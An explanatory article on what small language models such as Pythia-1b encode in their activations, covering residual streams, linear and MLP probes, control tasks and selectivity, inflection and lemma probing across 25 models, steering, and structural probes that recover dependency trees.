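# What structured information small language models encode in their internal activations

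## What small language models are and what it means for them to encode structure

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and its activations are the numbers it computes with those parameters each time it processes a text. Researchers who study activations tend to call a model small if it has up to about 3 billion parameters, and many of the models they examine have close to 1 billion. Training adjusts the parameters only to improve the model's predictions, and nobody programs grammar into it. But accurate prediction often depends on facts that the text does not mark explicitly, such as which of two nouns is the subject of the coming verb. Researchers therefore search the activations for signs of these facts, though they disagree about what such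 signs prove.

### One sentence, step by step

"The keys to the cabinet are" is a good test sentence because the verb must agree with "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses it with Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters. Pythia-1b has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, and keeps a vector of 2,048 numbers for each position in the text.

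A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words have their own tokens, and rare words break into pieces. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used a tokenizer built with byte-pair encoding, which starts from very short strings and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side. The example gives five tokens, numbered from zero: "The" (0), "keys" (1), "to" (2), "the" (3), "cabinet" (4). The model then has to predict "are". "Key" and "keys" are separate entries in the vocabulary, and nothing there marks one as the plural of the other.

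For each token the model looks up a starting vector of 2,048 numbers. This vector begins the residual stream at that position. A layer never replaces the stream; it reads the current vector and adds to it:

new stream = old stream + output of the layer's heads + output of the layer's neurons

A researcher who records the residual stream after each of Pythia-1b's 16 layers gets 80 vectors for the five tokens. Most studies of activations start from a collection like this.

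Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three vectors of 256 numbers, called the query, key and value (this "key" is unrelated to the keys in the sentence). To update position *i*, the head scores each position *j* by multiplying the query at *i* and the key at *j* entry by entry, summing the products, and dividing by 16, the square root of 256. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, uses them to average the value vectors, and adds a transformed copy of the result to the stream at *i*. If a head at "cabinet" puts most of its weight on "keys", it adds some of what the stream held at "keys" to the stream at "cabinet".

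Pythia is a decoder-only transformer, so at each position an attention head can use only that position and earlier ones. The vector at "keys" is therefore the same whether the text continues "to the cabinet" or "on the table". Pythia handles word order with rotary embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with position, so that the comparison between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Because Pythia adds no position signal to the starting vectors, any record of position in the residual stream has to come from the layers.

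MLP neurons work on one position at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a function that turns most negative sums into nearly zero, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Pythia-1b has 131,072 of these neurons and 128 heads. In the Pythia models, the heads and neurons of a layer work in parallel from the same input, so a neuron in layer 5 cannot use what a head in layer 5 brings from other positions. In the more common arrangement, the neurons run after the heads and can use their output.

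After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "cabinet" by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. This gives every token a score, or logit, which a final step converts into a probability. A model that handles agreement correctly gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Yao and colleagues divide this task into three parts. The model must register that the subject is plural, carry that fact to the position where it predicts the verb, and favour the matching verb form. In a transformer, only attention heads can carry information between positions, but experiments are needed to identify which heads do so here.

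### Where "small" ends, and which models recur

The 3-billion-parameter limit for small language models is a convention. *Less Is More* (2026), a paper on running language models inside a mobile app, uses it. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) sets the limit at 4 billion because a model below that size takes less than 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) goes up to 7 billion, and also reports a relative definition, in which a small model is 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest models of its time. Models on both sides of these limits stack the same kind of layers, but the smaller ones have fewer layers, fewer attention heads and narrower vectors.

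A model's parameter count depends on whether it includes the tables of token vectors. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 lists its smallest version at 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion with these tables included. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out when comparing model sizes. Pythia-1b has about 806 million parameters when counted this way.

Five families turn up again and again.

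| Family | Maker | Sizes researchers use, up to about 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 14M, 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B |
| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | 1B |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | 1B, 3B |
| Gemma | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B |

EleutherAI, a research group, built Pythia for this kind of study. It trained all the models in the original suite, which have up to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in total. For each model, it published 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training: one at the start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 on. Comparing the models layer by layer is awkward because larger models don't always have more layers. Pythia-410m has 24 layers with vectors of 1,024 numbers,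 while Pythia-1b has 16 layers with vectors twice as wide, so layer 12 is halfway through the first and three quarters of the way through the second.

OLMo 2 1B is the closest modern counterpart to Pythia-1b. According to Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B*, the two models have the same depth and width, but OLMo 2 1B has 16 heads per layer instead of 8 and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many. Ai2 also released the code, logs and many checkpoints. It later repeated the first 37,000 training steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The repeat started from the same parameters as the original run but is not identical to it, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*.

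Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 by cutting parts out of an 8-billion-parameter model and then training what remained to match the outputs of that model and of a 70-billion-parameter one (*Llama 3.2*, 2024). The structure inside Llama 3.2 1B may therefore come partly from those larger models, so it is poor evidence of what a model of that size would learn from text alone.

Gemma and Qwen models tend to be deeper for their size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) lists 26 layers for Gemma 2 2B and 28 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained on 18 trillion tokens, sixty times as many as Pythia. The newest small models also depart from the standard design. According to Qwen's model card, three in every four layers of Qwen3.5 0.8B use Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention that keeps a running summary of the earlier text, whereas an ordinary attention head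 draws on each earlier token separately. The walk through "The keys to the cabinet" therefore only partly describes how Qwen3.5 0.8B works.

Researchers choose small models for practical reasons. Reading or changing activations requires the weights, which the makers of the leading commercial models keep private and the makers of these five families publish. Studying learning also requires checkpoints, which is why *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) includes OLMo 2 and Pythia. But some much larger models have open weights too, so cost is also an important reason for choosing small ones. When Ai2 (2025) announced OLMo 2 1B, it listed quick iteration for researchers and work on local machines as advantages of the model's size. Lower costs also allow broader comparisons. Yao and colleagues could examine ten versions of Pythia-410m that differ in their random starting point, and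 *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) compares 25 models, 17 of which have 3 billion parameters or fewer, judging by their names.

### Syntax, semantics and the layout of the input

Syntax is the grammatical organisation of a sentence. It includes word class ("keys" is a noun and "to" a preposition), agreement (a plural subject takes a plural verb), and the tree, which records how words group together. A dependency tree shows this grouping by linking each word to the word it depends on. In the example, "to the cabinet" belongs to "keys", so "cabinet" is part of a description of the subject, and the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer.

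Semantics concerns meaning. For a single word, this may be whether "key" refers to a piece of metal, a part of a piano or the key of a melody. For a whole sentence, it is usually who did what to whom. "The guard handed the visitor the keys" and "The visitor got the keys from the guard" have different subjects, but in both the guard gives the keys and the visitor receives them. Linguists call parts like giver and receiver semantic roles.

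The layout of the input is simpler, and linguists would not call all of it language. For example, "keys" is at position 1 and is mentioned before "cabinet." Layout also includes binding, which *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) describes as associating an entity with an attribute and keeping that association while other tokens compete. In "The brass key opens the cabinet and the steel key opens the drawer," swapping "brass" and "steel" would leave exactly the same words, so a model that registered only which words had occurred could not determine which key opens the drawer.

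In ordinary English, the subject of a sentence is often the first noun, and it often names whoever acts. A researcher who trains a classifier to find subjects may therefore end up with one that finds first nouns. To avoid this, the researcher needs sentences in which the subject is not the first noun.

### Present, decodable, used

When researchers write that a model "encodes" whether a subject is singular or plural, they may mean that the information is present in the activations, that a simple classifier can read it from them, or that the model uses it to choose the verb form. Work on probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on activations, has often blurred these claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that work from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and adds that drawing conclusions from its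 presence still requires care.

Presence is the weakest claim. The subject's number is present in a vector if some decoder, however complicated, could guess the number better with the vector than without it. In information theory notation, where Z is the number (singular or plural) and R is the vector, this means that H(Z | R), the uncertainty about Z given R, is smaller than H(Z), the uncertainty without R. Presence at the position of "keys" is close to trivial, because "key" and "keys" have different vectors even before the first layer. Presence at "cabinet" is more informative, because the vector there is identical before the first layer in "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". If the subject's number is present at "cabinet" later on, at least one attention head has moved it there.

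A subject's number is linearly decodable if one set of weights and one threshold separate the vectors of plural sentences from those of singular sentences. A model can encode number without meeting this condition. Suppose it recorded number in two entries of the stream, *a* and *b*, with equal signs for plural and opposite signs for singular. The plural cases are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the singular cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear rule computes *ua* + *vb* + *c* and classifies the subject as plural when the result is positive. To get both plural cases right, *u* + *v* + *c* and −*u* − *v* + *c* must be positive, and adding the two shows that *c* must be positive. Adding the expressions for the singular cases shows that *c* must be negative. No linear rule can therefore classify all four cases correctly, although the product *ab* is positive for plural and negative for singular.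 Li and Subramani explain that the usual way to look for this situation is to train linear and nonlinear classifiers on the same activations and see whether the nonlinear ones do clearly better.

The linear case gets special attention because heads and neurons also begin with weighted sums of the stream, so a single neuron could pick up a linearly decodable property in one step. But a model may also use information that a linear probe misses. Two neurons could detect the property in the example with *a* and *b*, one responding when both entries are positive and the other when both are negative.

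The most troublesome failure is when a probe finds information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model has read "the keys to the cabinet", and at "cabinet" the subject's number lies along a single direction in the residual stream. If all later heads and neurons and the final matrix give that direction zero weight, a linear probe would recover the number perfectly, but the number would have no effect on the verb. This could easily happen if a head copied information from "keys" to help predict words related to locks, and copied the plural along with it. The model might then match the verb to the nearest noun and produce "is", even though the probe correctly classifies the subject as plural.

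Saying that a model uses information is therefore a causal claim, and testing it means changing the activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies image models, treats the presence of information and its use as separate questions that each need their own evidence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the related point that a probe's weights alone cannot show which directions the model depends on. For the example sentence, a researcher might replace the vector at "cabinet" in the plural run with the one from a run on "The key to the cabinet", then check whether "is" becomes more likely relative to "are". A shift shows that something in the vector affects the verb, but tying the effect specifically to the subject's number requires a narrower swap.

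Use also comes in degrees, and a small example from Ravulapalli and Chadha makes this clear. Translated into verbs, it goes as follows. Let Z be 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and let the last vector before the output hold exactly this number. The model gives "is" a score of 0 and "are" a score of Z − 2. "Are" then scores −1 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one, so the model always picks "is". A probe on the vector is right on every one of the model's errors, and it is tempting to conclude that the model had the information and threw it away before the output. It did not. If these two verbs are the only options, "are" gets a probability of about 27 per cent after a plural subject and 12 per cent after a singular one, so anyone who looks at the scores can recover the subject's number perfectly. Only the final choice hides it. The general rule, with S for the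 scores and Ẑ for the model's choice, is

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Information about the subject's grammatical number can be lost, but not gained, when the model turns its vector into scores and when it uses those scores to choose a word. A gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy doesn't show at which step the information was lost. Whether this imaginary model "uses" the number depends on which output we mean, because changing the stored number would always change the probabilities but never change the chosen verb.

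## Classifier probes for word identity and grammatical form

Many probing studies begin with properties of single words, because annotated text supplies thousands of labelled examples. One probe might use the vector at "keys" to predict the word's inflection (plural), and another might use it to predict the lemma, or dictionary form ("key"). Probes score well on both tasks in almost any language model, but it is hard to tell why, because a classifier can reach high accuracy without finding any grammar in the activations.

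### Fitting a probe

Li and Subramani follow the usual procedure, starting from text in which annotators have labelled every word. For English they use 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives, with 7,848 lemmas and eight kinds of inflection, including singular, plural, past and comparative. They run each sentence through a language model and save every layer's vector for each of these words. When the tokenizer splits a word, as Qwen2.5-1.5B's does for 36 per cent of them, in decoder-only models they take the vector at the last piece, which is the first position that can draw on the whole word. They divide the words into training, validation and test sets. Without changing the language model's parameters, they fit a separate probe for each layer on the training set, choose its settings on the validation set, and report its accuracy on the test set.

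The linear probe is a table of weights, W. Let X be a matrix with one row for each training word and one column for each number in the vector, which makes 1,536 columns for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Let Y have one row for each word and one column for each label, with a 1 under the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression chooses the W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term adds up the squared errors and the second penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

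W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and Li and Subramani set λ to 0.01. For a new word with vector *x*, the probe computes *x*W and picks the label with the highest score.

The penalty shrinks the probe's weights most in directions where the activations hardly vary. If the squared values along a principal direction of the data sum to *s*, ridge regression multiplies the weight that ordinary least squares would assign there by *s*/(*s* + λ). With λ at 0.01, the weight is almost unchanged when *s* = 100 and halved when *s* = 0.01. This keeps the probe from putting a very large weight on a small accidental pattern.

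*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses gradient descent to fit linear probes for part of speech, named entities and several other properties at each layer of Pythia-1b and Pythia-410m. Li and Kim use an even simpler method to probe for grammaticality in 25 models. Each probe is a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two classes.

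Even a linear probe can be large. With eight inflection labels, a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12,288 weights, but with one output for each English lemma it would have about 12 million. Li and Subramani also train a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 64 hidden units, usually called an MLP probe. If it is clearly more accurate than the linear probe, the model may store the property nonlinearly, as in the earlier example with *a* and *b*. But an MLP probe is also better at memorising, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

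### How much a probe can memorise

A probe can score highly at tagging words as nouns or verbs without using any grammatical information from the context. In a hypothetical test of 100 words, all of which also occur in the training set, ninety words, such as "cabinet", only ever have one tag. The other ten are all "lock", which is a noun in five cases ("the lock is old") and a verb in five ("they lock the door"). A probe that identifies each word and assigns it one memorised tag, ignoring the sentence, gets the ninety right and half of the ten, for a score of 95 per cent.

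Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to expose such a probe. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it as two steps: assign a random label to each word in the vocabulary, then relabel the whole corpus with these assignments. In the invented test, a coin toss might make "cabinet" a verb and "lock" a noun wherever they occur. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering what the coin decided. The memorising probe gets 100 per cent on this control task. A probe that reads a clean noun-or-verb signal and cannot tell one noun from another gets 100 per cent on the real task and about 50 on the control. Hewitt and Liang compare probes by the difference:

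selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The memorising probe has a selectivity of −5 points and the other about 50.

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on random ones, while an MLP probe scored 97.3 and 92.8. The MLP probe was thus far better at memorising but barely better on grammar. Its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, was 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. When the MLP's hidden layer was cut from 1,000 units to 10, its score on random tags fell to 80.6, but its score on real tags was still 97.2. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

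The two probes also made different mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, where the annotators had labeled it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" into a category that the vector did not contain. If they are right, an expressive probe can create a distinction that appears to have been in the vector already.

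Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. The first claim is a little too strong. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task barely resembles language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best way to solve the task is simply to memorise each word's label. A low control score therefore shows that the probe memorises badly on this task. That makes memorisation a less likely explanation of its score on the real task, but doesn't identify what the probe used instead.

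Researchers can rely less on the control in two ways. The first, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that needs a long list of exceptions therefore takes more bits to describe. The paper applied this measure to Hewitt and Liang's data and found that it did not require tuning the probe's size. The second is to test the probe on vocabulary it was not trained on, so that memorising the training vocabulary does not help. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* does this for probes that predict numerical properties of words and word sequences, using 80 per cent of the types for training and 20 per cent for testing.

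### Probing a model that has learned nothing

Even a well-designed probe on a real task may succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's training. A transformer with random parameters still gives each word its own starting vector, carries that vector through the residual stream and mixes in information from earlier words, which may be enough for a classifier to use. Researchers therefore train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model for comparison. To create such copies, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) draws the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, sets the biases to zero and the normalisation weights to one, and repeats this with three random draws. For Pythia, researchers can instead use the checkpoint from before the first training step.

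Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the network above them, which processes context. A linear probe on this untrained network still identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on, the probe scored 79.9 on the untrained network and 89.7 on the first layer. Learning to process context therefore improved accuracy on links between words by about ten points, but part-of-speech accuracy by less than one.

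If a trained model beats this baseline, the architecture and vocabulary cannot account for the whole score. Similar scores are harder to interpret. ELMo's second layer barely beat the untrained network on parts of speech, but its selectivity was 31.4 points, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe on the second layer did just as well with less access to word identity, so it must have relied more on something that ELMo had learned. Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that its small lead in accuracy may come only from words being easier to recognise there.

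### The order of layers in BERT

Much of the early work concerned BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in masked words. It uses the text on both sides of each word, unlike Pythia and the other decoder-only models. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) found that BERT's layers seemed to follow the steps of older language-processing software: parts of speech first, then sentence structure, semantic roles, and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

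The paper located each step by giving a probe access to more and more layers and recording how much each new layer improved its score. If layer *l* adds a gain of Δ*l*, the expected layer is

Σ *l* · Δ*l* / Σ Δ*l*

If layers 1, 2 and 3 improve a probe's score by 6, 3 and 1 points, for instance, the expected layer is 15/10, or 1.5. The order held on average, but in individual sentences BERT sometimes resolved higher-level structure first and revised lower-level structure afterwards. The expected layer also shows only where a probe stops improving, so part-of-speech information could remain in every later layer without changing it.

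Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, reached a similar conclusion using different tasks. Surface features were strongest in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They also found that BERT needed deeper layers to track agreement between a subject and a distant verb.

This was the standard account for years, although it was questioned early on. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) tested a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one on four tasks and found roughly the same order in both, though the most informative layers came earlier in the multilingual model. A closer look at part-of-speech tagging made the neat order harder to defend. The layers of a decoder-only model also serve a different purpose, because the model must predict the next token at each position.

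### Inflection and word identity in 25 models

Li and Subramani tested whether earlier findings hold for newer models. An October 2025 version of their paper, titled *Echoes of BERT*, covers eight tasks. The results below come from the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, which focuses on two tasks, inflection and lemma. It covers 25 models from BERT Base to Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of them with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and six languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish.

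In English, linear probes predict inflection with 90 to 98 per cent accuracy at each of the five depths for which Li and Subramani give figures. Lemma accuracy falls from between 83 and 98 per cent at the first depth to between 31 and 79 per cent at the last. Four small models show this pattern. GPT-2 XL is OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Goldfish is a family of 124-million-parameter models, each trained on a single language. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the first, middle and last layer. The random-label column is the inflection accuracy minus the selectivity that Li and Subramani report for inflection.

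| Model | Inflection | Random labels | Lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 92.9 / 97.3 / 91.5 | 64.0 / 42.4 / 36.2 | 90.6 / 73.7 / 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.3 / 95.9 / 93.0 | 71.4 / 37.0 / 38.2 | 84.5 / 61.0 / 59.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 93.6 / 96.3 / 94.8 | 80.5 / 39.8 / 43.6 | 94.4 / 69.4 / 72.8 |
| Goldfish English | 93.4 / 97.2 / 94.9 | 59.3 / 45.0 / 39.3 | 92.6 / 75.5 / 65.2 |

The Goldfish model does as well on inflection as models more than ten times its size, so encoding inflection evidently doesn't require a billion parameters.

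Random-label accuracy falls along with lemma accuracy because both tasks require the probe to identify the word. The decline with depth isn't steady. In Gemma-2-2B, the two accuracies rise together three quarters of the way up, lemma accuracy from 69.4 to 79.2 per cent and random-label accuracy from 39.8 to 50.8 per cent. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with a probe that had to recover the exact input token: accuracy fell with depth, partly recovered in later layers and dropped again near the end.

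This also changes how to read the selectivity figures. GPT-2 XL's selectivity for inflection nearly doubles from the first layer to the last, from 28.9 to 55.3 points, while its accuracy on inflection drops slightly. The whole increase comes from falling accuracy on the control task. In the first layer, the probe may well be recalling which words are plural. In later layers, it has much less information about word identity to use and still gets the inflection right, which is better evidence that the model represents inflection separately from the word. Pythia-6.9B shows the first-layer problem at its most extreme, with the probe scoring 94.2 per cent on inflection and 92.5 per cent on random labels.

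Selectivity for lemmas is low everywhere, below 19 points for linear probes in English. The control task gives each word one random label, which makes it nearly the same as the lemma task, so low selectivity is not evidence against the models encoding word identity. The main difference is that "key" and "keys" share an answer in the lemma task.

A model can retain a word's identity even when linear accuracy falls. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe identifies 61.0 per cent of lemmas and the MLP probe identifies 90.1 per cent. The MLP probe's control score is higher by about the same amount (80.5 against 49.3), and Li and Subramani tend to attribute such extra accuracy to memorisation. But a probe can use a memorised label only if it can recognise the word from the vector. Most of the identity must therefore still be present in that layer, in a form that a linear probe misses.

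For inflection, nonlinear probes add little. Li and Subramani subtract the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP probe's and get a difference near or below zero for most models and layers in English. Qwen2.5-1.5B is an exception, with a middle-layer selectivity of 64.7 points for the MLP probe and 58.9 for the linear one. But the MLP probe is no better at inflection there. Its selectivity is higher only because it scores lower on the control task, which uses random labels, and a probe can score lower on that task simply because it fails to learn it.

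Comparatives and superlatives make up just over 1 per cent of the English words, so a probe could misclassify all of them with little effect on its overall accuracy. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear probes recognise 97 per cent of plurals but only 80 per cent of comparatives and 69 per cent of superlatives, averaged over the layers.

There is less evidence from other languages, with six models in each: four versions of Qwen2.5, the multilingual model mT5-Base and the Goldfish model for that language. All six Goldfish models stay above 90 per cent on inflection at every reported depth. Qwen2.5-1.5B starts lower, at 74 per cent in German and 72 in Turkish. A quarter of the way up it reaches 93 in German, but in Turkish it never exceeds 87. Its Russian lemma accuracy rises instead of fading, from 32 per cent in the first layer to 90 a quarter of the way up. The tokenizer is probably the reason. If it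 cuts a Russian word into several pieces, the starting vector at the last piece represents only an ending, and attention heads have to bring in the rest before any probe can identify the word.

Li and Subramani also tracked two larger models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, through training. In Pythia-6.9B, inflection accuracy was already high at step 1, when the model was essentially untrained, and it stayed high while lemma accuracy declined. Raw accuracy alone would therefore have given the false impression that the model had a good command of English inflection from the start. Selectivity for inflection, however, did distinguish early checkpoints from late ones.

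### Steering in compressed layers

If a probe can read inflection from a vector, it might seem that a researcher could also change the inflection by pushing the vector in the right direction. Li and Subramani tested this form of steering. For each inflection *i* they took the average vector μ*i* of its words and subtracted the average of the other inflections' averages, multiplied by a strength α:

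s*i* = μ*i* − α · (average of μ*j* over all other inflections *j*)

They added s*i* to the vectors of 1,000 test words and recorded how often the linear probe switched its answer, with α at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100. The part shared by all inflections cancels out only at α = 1. At higher values, the formula also subtracts multiple copies of that shared part, so the result may not resemble any vector the model produces.

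They also measured how compressed each layer was by counting the principal components (independent directions of variation) needed to cover 90 per cent of the variance in its vectors. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the count falls from 835 in the first layer to 1 in the middle layer, then rises to 452 in the last. In GPT-2 XL it falls from 838 to 1 and rises to 914, while in Gemma-2-2B it falls from 1,129 to 794 and then 611. The drop to 1 coincides with a few very large entries in the vectors, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The probe still predicts inflection from Qwen2.5-1.5B's middle layer with 95.9 per cent accuracy, presumably using the small remainder of the variance.

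Li and Subramani report that steering becomes less effective in strongly compressed middle layers, although probe accuracy stays high. Even so, in most models the steering vectors switched the probe's answer in 98 to 100 per cent of cases at every depth. Li and Subramani single out one sharp drop, about three quarters of the way up DeBERTa-v3-Large, a relative of BERT. A plausible reason for weaker steering is that the huge entries dominate the averages, so much of the push goes in a direction unrelated to inflection. The probe can compensate by giving those entries tiny weights, an adjustment that plain averaging doesn't make.

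Probe accuracy is thus a poor guide to how easily steering can change a property, even when the change is measured with the probe itself. The experiment does not test whether the model uses this information, because Li and Subramani measured the effect of steering on the classifier and left its effect on the model's output for later work.

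## Probes for the tree structure of sentences

Researchers can identify "keys" as plural by probing its vector alone, but to find which verb it belongs to, they have to compare the vectors of different words in the sentence. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the best-known method for this, which searches for the whole dependency tree at once. The method recovers a large part of the tree from most models researchers have tried. It is much less clear whether models with more decodable trees are also better at grammar.

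### From links to distances

The tree distance between two words, T(*i*, *j*), is the number of links on the path between them. These distances determine the whole tree, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1. The structural probe is a linear map trained so that the distances between the mapped word vectors approximate the tree distances.

The map is a matrix B with one column for each number in the vector and as many rows as the researcher chooses. If h*i* and h*j* are the vectors of two words in some layer, the probe's distance between them is

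D(*i*, *j*) = ‖B(h*i* − h*j*)‖²

In words, the probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B, squares each entry of the result and adds up the squares. Training adjusts B to minimise

Σ (1/*n*²) Σ |T(*i*, *j*) − D(*i*, *j*)|

where the outer sum runs over sentences, the inner one over pairs of words, and *n* is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by *n*² keeps long sentences from dominating. The same B has to work for every sentence. With 64 rows, a probe on Pythia-1b has 131,072 weights.

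The squaring matters because ordinary distances can't represent a tree that branches. In "The dog chased the old cat", the words "chased", "the" and "old" all link to "cat". "Chased" and "the" are each one link from "cat" and two links from each other, so ordinary distances would force the three words onto a straight line with "cat" in the middle. The same holds for "chased", "cat" and "old". This would put "the" and "old" at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree.

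Hewitt and Manning had noticed only that squared distances worked better in practice. PAIR, a research group at Google, later explained why by showing that squared distances can represent any tree. Each link gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and crossing the link means moving one unit in that direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words is then the number of links between them. A sentence of 25 words needs 24 such directions, and Hewitt and Manning found no further gain in accuracy beyond 64 or 128 rows in the probe's matrix. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a model could approximate this arrangement without precisely coordinating the directions.

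A second probe adds the direction of the links. It uses another matrix, trained so that the squared length of each word's mapped vector matches the word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root of the tree. The deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

### "The dog chased the cat"

The root of this sentence is "chased". "Dog" and "cat" depend on it, and each "the" depends on its noun, which makes four links. Counting links along the paths gives these tree distances:

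| | The | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| chased | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| the | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Chased" and the second "the" are neighbours in the sentence but two links apart in the tree. A perfect probe could put "chased" at (0, 0, 0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0, 0, 0), the first "The" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "cat" at (0, 0, 1, 0) and the second "the" at (0, 0, 1, 1). The two articles differ by 1 in every coordinate, so their squared distance is 4, as in the table.

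A real probe only approximates these numbers, so researchers have to convert its output back into a tree. They usually use the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 for "the"–"cat", 0.9 for "The"–"dog", 1.2 for "dog"–"chased", 1.4 for "chased"–"the", 1.6 for "chased"–"cat" and more than 2 for every other pair. One way to find the tree is to add links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop. The first three links produce two groups, "The dog chased" and "the cat". The next, "chased"–"the", joins the groups and completes the tree. The true link, "chased"–"cat", is left out because it is longer and would now close a loop.

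The probe recovered three of the four true links, so its UUAS is 75 per cent. But its tree joins each word to the next, so it could be drawn from word order alone, without any knowledge of grammar. A tree that wrongly linked "dog" to "cat" would also score 75 per cent, though that is a different kind of mistake. UUAS also ignores the direction and type of each link, so even a perfect score on this sentence would not show which animal was the subject.

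Joining neighbouring words gives a UUAS of 48.9 per cent on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated sentences. Hewitt and Manning got 59.8 from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, 77.0 from ELMo's first trained layer and 82.5 from the best layer of BERT-large. Training ELMo's network added about 17 points. Hewitt and Manning also pointed out that a tree could explain correct verb agreement, because in the tree for "The keys to the cabinet are" the verb is nearer to "keys" than to "cabinet".

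### Which layers and which links

Probes usually recover trees best from the middle layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers, collected up to July 2025. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85 per cent recovered syntax. Fifty-six probing studies reported which layers were best for recovering syntactic information. These were most often the middle layers, though other layers typically contained some too.

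Graichen and colleagues warn that publication bias may have inflated this success rate. They also found that 81 per cent of the methods were purely observational, meaning that researchers did not change the activations to see what happened. BERT and its variants account for 58 per cent of the results, so the rule about middle layers is based largely on models that process each word using the words on both sides of it.

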